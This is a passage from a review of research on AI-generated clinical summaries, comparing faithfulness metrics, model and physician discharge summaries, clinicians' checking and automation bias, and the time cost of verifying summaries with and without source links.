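| GPT-4's summary | 0.55 / 0.83 / 0.35 | 0.41 / 0.78 / 0.43 | 0.27 / 0.91 / 0.38 |
| Unsupported claims deleted | 0.57 / 0.88 / 0.35 | 0.46 / 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.92 / 0.38 |
| Key sentences copied in | 0.64 / 0.84 / 0.39 | 0.42 / 0.83 / 0.41 | 0.34 / 0.90 / 0.40 |
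| Both | 0.64 / 0.88 / 0.39 | 0.49 / 0.92 / 0.45 | 0.34 / 0.89 / 0.40 |

On radiology reports, deleting unsupported claims raised SummaC from 0.55 to 0.57, while copying in sentences without deleting anything raised it to 0.64. On patients' questions, the whole gain came from copying. Adding quotations to a summary can therefore raise its faithfulness score even if an invented claim remains. The entailment gains are also partly circular, because the first step uses a similar score to decide what to delete. Nagar and colleagues recognise this and also publish rankings without the entailment score.

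Two orthopaedic surgeons compared the hybrid with the earlier best method, GPT-4 given worked examples, on radiology reports relevant to their specialty, without knowing which method had written which summary. When neither summary had invented or missing information, they had no overall preference. In the difficult cases they preferred the hybrid 46% of the time and the earlier method 8%, which the paper describes as six times more often. The published percentages are consistent with only 13 difficult cases, so the ratio may rest on six cases against one. Over all cases, the automatic scores correlated poorly with the surgeons' preferences (0.39 for QuestEval, 0.15 for SummaC and −0.17 for entailment).

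One of the paper's examples shows how deletion can go wrong. The report described a small pneumothorax and a nasogastric (nose-to-stomach) tube that had slipped back and needed advancing. GPT-4's summary stated that there was no pneumothorax and added two other unsupported claims. The software deleted all three but failed to add the sentence about the tube, which it had identified as important. The final summary, "Left basilar atelectasis" (a partly collapsed area at the base of the left lung), is faithful, but a doctor who relied on it would not know about the tube or the pneumothorax.

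### Comparing systems that copy equally

A faithfulness score can rise because a system paraphrases more accurately or because it copies more. *FEQA* (2020) reported that factual errors became more frequent as summary sentences became more abstractive. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) devised a way to tell the two explanations apart, using news headlines and how-to articles.

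Ladhak and colleagues sorted the training examples into four groups by coverage, the share of copied words, and trained a separate copy of BART on each group, which produced four models that copied to different degrees. For each of 200 articles, three people judged whether each model's summary was faithful. Plotting faithfulness against coverage for the four models gives a *faithfulness–abstractiveness curve*, which shows how faithful a model with no special safeguards is at each level of copying. A new system is better at paraphrasing only if it lies above the curve. Ladhak and colleagues call the gap between the system and the curve *effective faithfulness*.

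The table gives their results for headlines. The last column is the curve's estimated height at each system's coverage, found by drawing straight lines between the four points.

| System | Coverage | Judged faithful | Curve at same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, most abstractive quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% | – |
| BART, second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% | – |
| BART, third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% | – |
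| BART, most extractive quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% | – |
| BART, all examples | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Dependency arc entailment | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Two earlier methods try to make summaries more faithful. Loss truncation drops the training examples a model fits worst, and dependency arc entailment trains only on words that a checker accepts. Both appear three to four points more faithful than BART trained on all the examples, but neither is more faithful than a plain model that copies as much.

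Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from extra copying. Their main figures do not quite support that, since moving along the curve from 76% to 80% coverage accounts for less than one point. The safer conclusion is that training BART on the right quarter of the data would have done as well as either method. Differences of about a point are also within the noise for a sample of 200 articles.

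The selector, the researchers' own system, chose the most abstractive of the four models' summaries that a checker rated faithful. It copied much less than BART trained on all the data and was slightly more faithful, scoring about 2.5 points above the curve. At least for headlines, a system can rewrite more without making more errors.

No clinical study appears to have compared systems in this way. Without a curve for radiology reports, for example, nobody can tell whether the uMedSum hybrid is more faithful than a plain model that copies as much. The closest clinical work is the study of hospital courses by Adams and colleagues. They chose summaries spread evenly from the least to the most copied, but one model wrote all of them, so the study could not compare systems.

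A clinical curve would also need a stricter test than the headline one, in which people judged only whether the article supported the summary. An outdated plan copied from a note would pass that test. Because copied text can mislead in this way, Zhang and colleagues counted misleading extracts as errors in their work on news. Clinicians would have to check each statement against the whole record and judge how serious each error is. In the hospital courses, clinicians rated 57% of the incorrect details as critical, meaning they could harm the patient's present or future treatment, compared with 37% of the missing ones.

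## Generative summaries compared with physicians' own

Since 2023, most clinical researchers have compared generative summaries with physicians' own rather than with extracts. In older experiments, researchers scored machine summaries by how closely they resembled the physician's. Once models such as GPT-4 could write summaries that a doctor might sign, researchers could hide the authorship and ask other doctors which version was better. Hospitals also need this comparison, because the tool would replace a physician's draft.

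Studies that compare generated summaries with physicians' own can show whether generated text meets the standard of current practice. They show little about how copying compares with rewriting, because neither summary is an extract and physicians mix pasted text with new. Physicians and models also differ in the patient information, time and instructions they have, so a better score for either can have several causes. But physicians rewrite too, so counting unsupported statements in both summaries shows whether software adds more of them than physicians do.

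### Short texts in 2023

The best-known early comparison is *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization*, by Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023), published in a journal in 2024. They tested eight models and chose GPT-4, with as many worked examples in the prompt as would fit. Ten physicians compared its summaries with those written by medical experts. Five radiologists judged summaries of radiology reports, and five hospitalists (doctors who specialise in inpatient care) judged summaries of progress notes and patients' written questions. For each task, the physicians all read the same 100 source texts, each with two unlabelled summaries in random order, and decided which summary was more complete, had less false information and had less unimportant information.

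The physicians rated the two summaries as equivalent in 45% of cases, GPT-4's as better in 36% and the expert's as better in 19%. The summaries were about the same length, so GPT-4 did not win on completeness by writing more. The researchers also counted three kinds of fabricated information, as a share of the samples:

| Type of error | GPT-4 | Medical experts |
|---|---|---|
| Misread an ambiguous statement | 6% | 9% |
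| Changed an existing fact | 2% | 4% |
| Invented information | 5% | 12% |

In one case, a reader blamed the model for adding a urinary tract infection that was not in the progress note, but the expert had added it.

The paper's title is broader than its evidence, which comes mostly from short texts. The radiology reports averaged between 52 and 160 tokens across collections, and the patients' questions averaged 83. Only the progress notes, at about 1,000 tokens, were longer than a few sentences. The researchers left a fourth task, summarising doctor–patient conversations, out of the physicians' comparison because the texts were too long for readers. With sources this short, a model has little text to search and few contradictions to resolve. The radiology task also put the experts at a disadvantage. A radiologist who summarises a scan has seen the images, so some of the information they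 seemed to invent may have been true observations missing from the written findings.

### Whole hospital stays in San Francisco

A hospital stay is a harder test, because many people write the notes over several days. Williams, who led the emergency-department study of GPT-4's errors, also led *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025). The researchers randomly chose 100 stays at the University of California, San Francisco, each lasting three to six days and with no more than 31,000 tokens of notes (about 23,000 words). GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023, received the notes and wrote the narrative part of the discharge summary, which explains why the patient came in and what happened.

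Twenty-two attending physicians compared these narratives with the ones that physicians had written at the time, without knowing which was which. Fourteen were hospitalists, and two of them checked both versions for each stay against the full set of notes to find errors. The other eight worked in primary care or nursing facilities, where they normally receive such summaries. All 22 rated the general quality of the texts, with four raters for each stay.

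| | Generated | Physicians' |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, out of 5 | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Conciseness, out of 5 | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Coherence, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.01 |
| Comprehensiveness, out of 5 | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Potential harm of the whole summary, 0 to 7 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

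The differences in overall quality and hallucinations were not statistically significant, and the raters had no clear preference for either version. The other differences in the table were significant. The generated narratives were easier to read but less detailed. Mehri and colleagues later found the same in Groningen.

The generated narratives and the physicians' own had equal quality scores, but the generated ones had 60% more errors. Omissions account for about four-fifths of the difference. The average potential harm per error was nearly the same, at 1.35 for the model's errors and 1.34 for the physicians'. The generated narratives probably scored worse for overall harm because each contained more errors. Eleven errors, six by the model and five by physicians, reached a score of 4, the level of possible permanent harm. All but one were omissions.

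GPT-4 Turbo added unsupported statements to these summaries no more often than the physicians did, which bears on the concern that generative summaries introduce invented facts. This does not mean that physicians make things up as often as the model does. Some of their unsupported statements may come from what they learned on the day of discharge, though the study could not check this.

The blinding was also imperfect. The physicians' narratives used more abbreviations and had more gaps where the university had removed identifying details, so some reviewers may have guessed which summaries physicians wrote.

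### One sentence in the emergency department

Emergency physicians usually open a note with a single sentence that gives the patient's relevant history and the reason for the visit. Golchini and colleagues asked 21 emergency physicians (12 attendings and nine residents) to compare the treating physicians' sentences with ones that GPT-4o wrote from old hospital notes. For each of 99 visits, one reviewer read the two unlabelled sentences in random order, along with the notes that had been available to the model. The researchers had given the model a list of standard abbreviations, partly so that reviewers would not recognize its sentences by their style.

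| | Generated | Physicians' |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, out of 5 | 4.18 | 3.40 |
| Completeness, out of 5 | 3.69 | 3.25 |
| Clinical usefulness, out of 5 | 3.88 | 3.21 |
| Preferred by the reviewer | 50 visits | 38 visits |

For the remaining 11 visits, the reviewers had no preference. All three differences in ratings were statistically significant, but the preferences alone are compatible with an even split. Leaving out ties, the reviewers preferred the generated sentence 57% of the time, with a confidence interval of 46% to 67%.

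The accuracy ratings favour the model because they measure faithfulness to the notes in the reviewers' packets rather than factual accuracy. The reviewers had only those old notes, while the treating physicians had examined the patient and heard the story first-hand. Suppose the patient in the invented record came to an emergency department a month later and explained that her doctors had stopped apixaban after a bleed. Her physician would write "off apixaban". If the day 5 note was the only one in the reviewer's packet that mentioned the drug, that sentence would look wrong, and a generated sentence with "on apixaban" would look right.

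Golchini and colleagues recognise this and describe their results as "likely upper bounds" on the model's advantage. They discarded 12 of 111 completed reviews in which the physician's sentence gave a different reason for the visit from the one supplied to the model, but smaller mismatches remained.

One reviewer preferred a physician's sentence because it mentioned unstable vital signs and "would prompt me to see the patient sooner". Another preferred the generated sentence because it got the date of a procedure right. In one case, both sentences stated as fact that the patient had a clot in a vein of the brain, which doctors had earlier suspected but the final scan did not appear to show. In another, only one of the two sentences mentioned that the patient was not taking an anticoagulant for a known clot in the leg.

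### Five London hospitals

The strongest result in favour of generated summaries comes from Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five public hospitals in London. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers there developed the prompt. They first watched resident doctors write discharge summaries to learn which notes the doctors opened and what they took from them. Four residents then chose 52 hospital stays from among patients they had treated and worked with data scientists on the prompt over three rounds, using the November 2023 version of GPT-4. The prompt followed British guidance on two sections of the discharge summary, the clinical summary and the plan, which includes requests to the family doctor.

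After the first round, the team removed types of notes that the residents considered less useful, including some nursing notes, and added four of the best summaries to the prompt as examples. When notes were too long for the model, the team had GPT-4 delete repeated passages and told it to leave the remaining words unchanged.

In each round the residents answered the question "would you be willing to sign your name to it?" They refused 47% of the summaries in the first round and 18% in the second. Much of that improvement may come from a change to the form, which added the answer "yes, with minor changes" in the second round. The share of summaries that the residents would sign without changes rose only from 53% to 54%. In a final test on nine hospital stays that the team had held back, the residents accepted eight summaries, but only three without changes. The team did not compare the summaries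 with doctors' own.

Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues (2026) added that comparison in *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries*, published in JAMA Network Open in November. They used GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model from 2024. According to Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries*, the study covered 1,294 hospital stays. About half had a generated summary and the rest had a clinician's, so the two groups of summaries described different patients. Twelve doctors who routinely write discharge summaries judged them without knowing whether a clinician or the model had written each one. Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, reports that the doctors checked the summaries against the full electronic record, and gives the scores for potential harm.

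| | Generated (645) | Clinicians' (649) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would sign with minor or no changes | 92% | 70% |
| Clinical summary scored 3 or more for potential harm | 26.2% | 45.1% |
| Plan and requested actions scored 3 or more for potential harm | 26.8% | 51.5% |

The researchers designed the study to test whether generated summaries were at least not much worse than physicians' own. The generated summaries were 22.2 percentage points more likely to be fit for signing, and they did better on accuracy, completeness, tone and clarity by 19 to 29 points.

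The harm scores make the 92% acceptance rate less reassuring. The doctors rejected only about 8% of the generated summaries but gave 26.2% a harm score of 3 or more for missing or incorrect information in the clinical summary. At least 18% of the generated summaries must therefore have received such a score and still been judged acceptable with minor changes at most. In those cases the minor change may have been to correct a dangerous omission, and a busy doctor who signed the draft without making it would leave the patient at risk.

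### Testing the claim that models outperform doctors

*Towards Inpatient Discharge Summary Automation via Large Language Models*, a study from Stony Brook University, compared discharge summaries generated by GPT-4o with the hospital's own. Faculty physicians rated the generated summaries higher for quality and conciseness but about the same for factuality and completeness. Newspapers and blogs have presented such results as a contest between AI and doctors. Newsday, for example, covered the study in November 2026 under a headline that began "AI beats doctors" (Spangler, 2026). The ratings support the narrower claim that the model was better at writing short, readable text.

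The London result is broader, and it conflicts with the San Francisco result, in which generated narratives scored higher for potential harm than physicians' own. The difference in models doesn't easily explain the conflict, since the London study used the smaller one. The quality of the physicians' summaries is a more likely explanation. London's clinicians had already sent out their summaries, but the reviewing doctors would have refused to sign 30% of them. The London study also scored the plan, the section where its clinicians did worst, while the San Francisco study scored only the narrative.

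Almost any study that checks summaries against the notes penalises physicians for including what they knew but had not written in the notes, as happened with the emergency sentences and with the discharge summaries that Dua and colleagues analysed. Such a study can also miss what a generated summary leaves out. If the team in the invented record agreed by the bedside to restart apixaban in two weeks, and the physician put this only in the discharge summary, a reviewer with the notes might mark the instruction as unsupported. The generated summary could not include the instruction, and the reviewer would not notice that it was missing.

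Physicians' unwritten knowledge can account for their apparent fabrications, but not for their omission of information that is in the record, such as a test result. In London the generated summaries scored higher for completeness as well as accuracy, so unwritten knowledge can explain only part of their lead.

In the San Francisco and London studies, physicians had written their summaries during normal work, with other patients waiting. A hospital can use that comparison to judge whether its letters would improve, but it doesn't show whether a model summarises better than a doctor can. When doctors instead write summaries for an experiment, from the records of patients they have never met, they are not rushed by ward work, and they lack what a treating physician knows about a patient beyond the record.

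The results of such studies are mixed. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a pilot randomised trial with simulated cases, documents written by the model alone scored lowest in most areas, for both discharge summaries and referrals. Clinicians who worked with the model scored highest, with 7.8 out of 10 for discharge summaries. But in a South Korean study reported by the urgent-care journal JUCM, six emergency physicians wrote notes for 50 cases, and reviewers gave the model's drafts the highest score for completeness:

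| Completeness, out of 5 | Score |
|---|---|
| Physician alone | 4.03 |
| Model's draft edited by a physician | 4.23 |
| Model's draft alone | 4.34 |

The physicians apparently removed more than they added. Some of what they cut may have been clutter, since irrelevant detail does not lower completeness scores. However, the edited notes also scored higher than the physicians' own for conciseness. Haste therefore explains some of the models' advantage in routine records, but probably not all.

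The seniority of the doctors being compared also matters. *Comparison of the Quality of Discharge Letters Written by Large Language Models* compared GPT-4 with junior clinicians, using fictional records of five urology patients. Junior doctors write these letters in many hospitals, so the comparison is realistic, but a model that matches them has not been shown to match the consultant who knows the case. Fictional records also tend to be tidier than real ones, which makes the model's task easier.

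The evidence comes mostly from short admissions. The San Francisco sample included only stays of six days or less, and half of the London patients stayed three days or less. In New York, Small and colleagues chose stays of four to eight days. The London team developed its prompt on stays averaging 15 days, but only nine of those stays were in the final test. A patient who spends a month in hospital under several teams has far more notes, more outdated plans and more need of a good summary. If models do worse than physicians mainly because they leave things out, as in San Francisco, longer stays could widen the gap. They could also narrow it, because a tired doctor reading 40 notes leaves things out too. These studies don't show which happens.

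Reviewers in these studies were not responsible for the patient. They had time set aside and a form with instructions to look for errors, and no family doctor acted on what they approved. A high rating shows that a careful reader with the record at hand finds a text acceptable, but not that a hurried author would catch the errors before signing or that patients would do better. Imperial's researchers plan to study next whether family doctors find the summaries useful and easy to work with. Two American studies have come closer to daily work. In New York, residents edited both the physician's and the model's version before anyone compared them. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week pilot at Stanford in which 11 hospitalists used drafts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, in an inpatient unit.

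## How far clinicians trust and check summaries

Whether a faulty summary does harm on a ward depends partly on how closely the doctor reads it before relying on it.

*Stated trust* is the trust clinicians report to researchers. For example, Mehri and colleagues asked reviewers in Groningen whether they would trust each summary in routine use. *Actual reliance* is acting on a summary, such as by signing a draft or answering a question from the summary without opening the notes. Reliance is *justified* if the summary is accurate enough for the task, or if the clinician checks the parts that may be wrong.

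Clinicians who distrust a summary may not always check it. A doctor who distrusts generated text may still sign a letter stating that the team restarted apixaban, without checking the chart, because her shift ended an hour ago. Another may distrust a correct summary and reread the whole chart unnecessarily.

*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of trust and checking among staff at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, early in 2026. Of the 126 physicians, nurses and public health specialists who gave usable answers, 56 used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week. Most of them used ChatGPT, typically for referral letters and discharge summaries. On average they reported checking 70.3% of the drafts line by line, though people tend to overstate how carefully they check. Those who trusted the tools more tended to check less,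 but the correlation was modest (−0.31) and the survey could not show which came first.

In the same group, 64.3% had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's care. That figure covers only the errors they noticed, and someone who never checks would report none. Regular users were nearly as likely as everyone else to be concerned about factual mistakes (73.2% compared with 77.1%).

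### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss its mistakes. A clinician may act on something false, for example by prescribing apixaban because the summary wrongly lists it as restarted. She may also fail to act, for example by not repeating a blood test because the summary left out the bleed. According to Stoiacovici and colleagues, research on decision-support software has found that automation bias varies with the complexity of the task, the user's experience and the workload. People can also do the opposite and abandon an algorithm after seeing it make one mistake, even though it does better than they do.

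Automation bias is hard to prove because clinicians also miss errors in their colleagues' notes, which is how errors in a pasted plan can persist for days. A study has to show that clinicians miss more errors when a machine wrote the text, or that they would have made fewer errors without it.

### Three minutes of editing in New York

The NYU Langone experiment by Small and colleagues came close to such a test. For each of 100 general medicine admissions, the researchers had two hospital courses, one written by physicians and one drafted by Epic's tool, which ran on 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They defined a good hospital course as complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulations, and trained ten residents to edit towards that standard.

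To simulate a busy ward, each resident had ten minutes to read the patient's record, excluding the discharge narrative, and then three minutes to improve each version. The residents did not know who had written each one.

| Average per hospital course | Generated | Physicians' |
|---|---|---|
| Length before editing | 282 words | 226 words |
| Length after editing | 237 words | 207 words |
| Share of the text edited | 31.5% | 44.8% |
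| Characters changed | 617 | 782 |
| Characters added | 197 | 359 |
| Change in meaning | 2.4% | 4.9% |

The share edited is the smallest number of character changes needed to turn the original into the edited version, divided by the length of the longer version. The generated drafts started out longer, which lowers their share. The number of characters changed did not differ by a statistically significant amount, but residents added significantly less to the generated drafts.

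Eight hospitalists then compared the edited versions, again without knowing who wrote each one, after spending ten minutes with each record. Two hospitalists judged each pair, for a total of 200 comparisons. They rated the generated versions more complete and found no significant difference in conciseness, cohesion or the total score. They preferred the physicians' version on confabulations in 52 comparisons and the generated version in 19, and saw no difference in 129. They rated the physicians' version only slightly better in 43 of those 52.

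Small and colleagues treat the lower share of edits as a sign that the generated drafts were better. The completeness ratings support this, but residents could also have edited less because they overlooked errors.

The researchers also call the result the first evidence that generated drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors. A simpler possible explanation is that the generated drafts contained more confabulations to begin with and the residents removed the same proportion from both versions. Nobody counted the errors before editing. The experiment is a weak test of whether clinicians defer to machines, because the residents did not know which drafts came from a model, though some may have guessed. It is better evidence that a short edit is not enough to remove the errors.

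Reading a 282-word draft at 240 words a minute takes up about 70 seconds of the three minutes, which leaves under two minutes to compare it with a record the resident has only just skimmed. Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, add that the residents had never met the patients, which may have made subtle errors harder to spot. A doctor who takes over a ward the day before a discharge is in much the same position.

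After the study, NYU and Epic changed the tool so that each fact in a draft links to the note it came from. Small told Becker's Hospital Review (*How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*) that users need to know that a model can make errors and can also persuade them that its text is right. NYU planned a randomised trial to compare the quality of notes, and the time they took, between clinicians with and without the tool. The links are a sensible addition, but the published experiment tested drafts without them, so it did not measure how many errors they prevent.

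### Errors that doctors catch and errors they miss

Clinicians seem to catch some kinds of error far more often than others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial that randomised 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department. For each child, doctors either assembled the discharge document from standard templates or edited a draft written by an open-weight language model on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of whom had a generated draft.

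Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions (82%) but caught only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly (27%). The numbers are small, and several errors may have come from the same draft, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

A doctor who has just examined a child will probably notice if the summary includes a symptom that nobody mentioned. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because it resembles something in the note. "MS", for instance, can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or morphine sulphate. A link to the source does not help much, because it leads only to "MS". An extractive summary would copy "MS" unchanged, which is ambiguous but not false.

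In this trial, reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential, and families in both groups understood the discharge information equally well. But the trial took place in a single department and did not follow the children's health afterwards. Yesil concludes that hospitals should compare unedited drafts with the signed versions, because the number of edits doesn't measure the errors a doctor overlooked. The share of text edited at NYU has the same limitation.

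### Optional drafts at Stanford

The ten-week Stanford pilot of the MedAgentBrief tool tested reliance on AI drafts in ordinary work, where the 11 hospitalists could ignore them. It ran on one unit from August to October 2025. Each night, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a hospital course from the physicians' notes, refined it and checked it for hallucinations. It also linked each statement to its source note, according to the medical news service epocrates. The physicians received the drafts by email every morning.

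The unit discharged 384 patients during the pilot, and physicians used the drafts, with edits, in 219 of the discharge summaries (57%). They also gave feedback on 100 unedited drafts, and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. The conference abstract *MedAgentBrief* breaks down their ratings of potential harm:

| Rating of the unedited draft | Drafts |
|---|---|
| No potential for harm | 88 |
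| Mild harm possible but unlikely | 9 |
| Mild harm likely or extremely likely | 2 |
| Moderate harm likely | 1 |

In the most serious case, according to Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*, the draft reported that a patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics but left out that the nine-day course was already complete and that the oral drug was there to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Two independent investigators later judged that the draft posed no risk. TechTarget reports that typical omissions were plans for stable chronic conditions and doubts about the diagnosis. If a doubt is left out, the next doctor may treat a suspected diagnosis as settled.

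Physicians chose which drafts to comment on, so the 100 drafts with feedback are not a fair sample. They commented on 88 of the 219 drafts they used (40%) but only 12 of the 165 they did not use (7%). If they tended to ignore poor drafts, many of the worst received no feedback. The error counts also include only what physicians noticed while working, so the two hallucinations counted would not include any invented details they missed.

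April Liang, a Stanford hospitalist and one of the researchers, found the drafts most helpful for complex patients with long stays whom she met shortly before discharge. One draft drew attention to a patient's anaemia, which was not the reason for the stay but was something the family doctor needed to know about. The benefit is plausible because the draft covered days before Liang met the patient, but this would also have made it harder for her to spot mistakes about those days from memory.

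The pilot had no control group, so the changes in well-being and time are before-and-after comparisons, and a quieter season or enthusiasm for a new tool could have produced some of the improvement. Among the ten physicians who completed both surveys, the average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. The drop was statistically significant, although scores rose for two physicians. Average perceived mental workload fell from 57.5 to 52.3 out of 100, but this drop could be due to chance, and workload rose for three physicians.

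Physicians' estimates of the time saved were much higher than the savings recorded in the logs. Over 65% thought the drafts saved time, and nearly a third put the saving at more than 15 minutes per summary. The record system had logs from before the pilot for seven physicians. Five of them became faster, by at most 2.9 minutes per summary, and two became slower, by at most 1.5 minutes. The researchers suggest that checking and revising felt like less effort than writing from scratch. That may be a real benefit, but a survey about time saved can't replace measuring it.

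The tool stayed in use for six months after the pilot. Stanford switched it off in April 2026, before its health record supplier introduced a similar product. These results may not apply to that product.

### Summaries of the whole chart

The hospitalists at Stanford were writing about patients under their own care, a safeguard that chart summaries for other readers lack. The software also often covers only part of the record. Bodanki and colleagues audited Epic's inpatient summary tool, IP Insights, across seven hospitals of the Mount Sinai system in New York. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the audit covered 706 summaries of 445 patient encounters, and the tool had used an average of 5.8% of the available notes.

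Yesil Science overstates the loss when it describes this as ignoring more than 94% of the record, because clinical notes repeat one another so much that a few recent ones can contain most of the important facts. But a selection can still leave out a crucial note, such as the day 3 note in the apixaban record.

The researchers built software that split each summary into atomic claims and flagged possible hallucinations. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on another five. In the test, its labels matched physicians' labels on 286 of 295 claims (96.95%). They then ran it on the remaining 671 summaries, where it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims, or about seven in a summary of 60 claims.

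A flag means only that the software judged a claim to be a hallucination, although Yesil Science calls the flagged claims fabricated. If all nine disagreements in the test were false alarms, and the software raised false alarms at the same rate in the full audit, they would account for about three of the 11.79 percentage points, or roughly a quarter of the flags. Five summaries are too few to estimate this share well, so it could be higher or lower.

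The tool was also inconsistent. When the researchers generated a summary again, the two versions matched word for word in 32.7% of 385 pairs and had the same meaning in only 37.9%. Both versions in a pair could be accurate if they selected different facts. But a clinician who has checked one version can't assume that the next contains the same claims, and two doctors summarizing the same patient separately may get different information.

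Clinicians at Mount Sinai were divided about the tool. While 97.8% of those surveyed found it easy to use, 45.9% were comfortable relying on its output with little checking and 45.3% expected it to make them more efficient. Yesil Science interprets the 45.9% as scepticism. But if even a modest share of the flagged claims are real errors, the greater concern is that nearly half of the clinicians trust the text too much. The survey measured only stated trust, so it doesn't show how many actually skip the checking.

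Stanford's own chart tool, ChatEHR, lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record in a chat window. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,075 users had completed its training, which stresses the need to verify the output. They opened about 23,000 sessions in roughly the first three months after the launch in September 2025, and summaries were the most common request. In about three-quarters of the sessions, the user asked only one question.

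Automated checking of 719 summaries found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims in each, of which 1.60 were inaccuracies and 0.73 were hallucinations. About half of the summaries had one unsupported claim or none. In an earlier pilot, manual review found that errors mostly concerned the order of events, numbers such as laboratory values, who had done what, and the overall plan of care.

Only about 5% of ChatEHR users gave feedback on its answers, so the hospital cannot depend on users to report errors. Shah and colleagues warn that checking may decline as people get used to the tool, and recommend tracking how often users open the source documents, which would measure reliance more directly than a survey. ChatEHR did not yet link facts to their exact place in the record, though the team planned to add this.

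Relying on a summary can also be the right decision. One pathologist could not classify a tumour in a lymph node after almost 70 stains. ChatEHR found a diagnosis from another institution, a rare form of squamous cell carcinoma, and a second group of specialists confirmed it. The pathologist treated the output as a lead to follow up, which is a safe way to use a tool that is sometimes wrong.

### What checking costs

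Shah and colleagues estimate that ChatEHR could save $2.2 million a year in physicians' time. The estimate assumes that each query saves ten minutes of searching, with about 100 daily users asking three questions each. It doesn't subtract time spent verifying answers. For any summary, the time a careful reader needs is:

> Total time = reading time + (statements checked × time per check)

The table compares three invented summaries that make the same ten statements about a patient. The first is short and has no links. In the second, each statement appears beside the passage it came from. The third is as short as the first, but clicking a statement opens its source. The inputs are all assumptions, since none of the studies described here timed individual checks.

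| Assumption | Short, no links | Longer, with quotations | Short, with links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 120 words | 360 words | 120 words |
| Reading time at 240 words a minute | 30 seconds | 90 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Time to check one statement | 45 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |

The 45 seconds are for finding the right note and the right line in it. The five seconds are for deciding whether a quotation that the clinician has already read supports the statement. These assumptions give the following totals, in seconds:

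| Statements checked | Short, no links | Longer, with quotations | Short, with links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 90 | 30 |
| 1 | 75 | 95 | 40 |
| 2 | 120 | 100 | 50 |
| 5 | 255 | 115 | 80 |
| 10 | 480 | 140 | 130 |

The short summary without links is quicker than the quoted one only if the clinician checks no more than one statement. The quotations add 60 seconds of reading but save 40 seconds per check, so the two summaries take the same time at 1.5 checks (60/40). If a good search function cut the time needed to find a passage from 45 seconds to 15, the break-even point would rise to six checks.

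The short summary with links is quickest for any number of checks up to ten. However, the clinician has to decide to click a link, whereas quotations are already on the page. Clinicians may therefore check a quoted summary more than a linked one, even if each check takes the same time.

Suppose one of the ten statements is wrong and the clinician has three minutes, as the NYU residents did for editing. Without links, she can read the summary and check three statements, which gives her a 30% chance of checking the incorrect one if she picks at random. With quotations or links, she has time to check all ten. In practice clinicians choose what to check, and the paediatric trial suggests they are good at spotting additions with no basis in the notes but poor at spotting errors that look familiar.

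A clinician who checks nothing finishes reading either short summary in 30 seconds. A hospital that measures only the minutes saved may therefore reward clinicians for not checking, and would see no advantage in paying for links.

The calculation covers only the statements in the summary. Checking them, however quickly, finds neither omissions nor outdated lines that the notes really contain.
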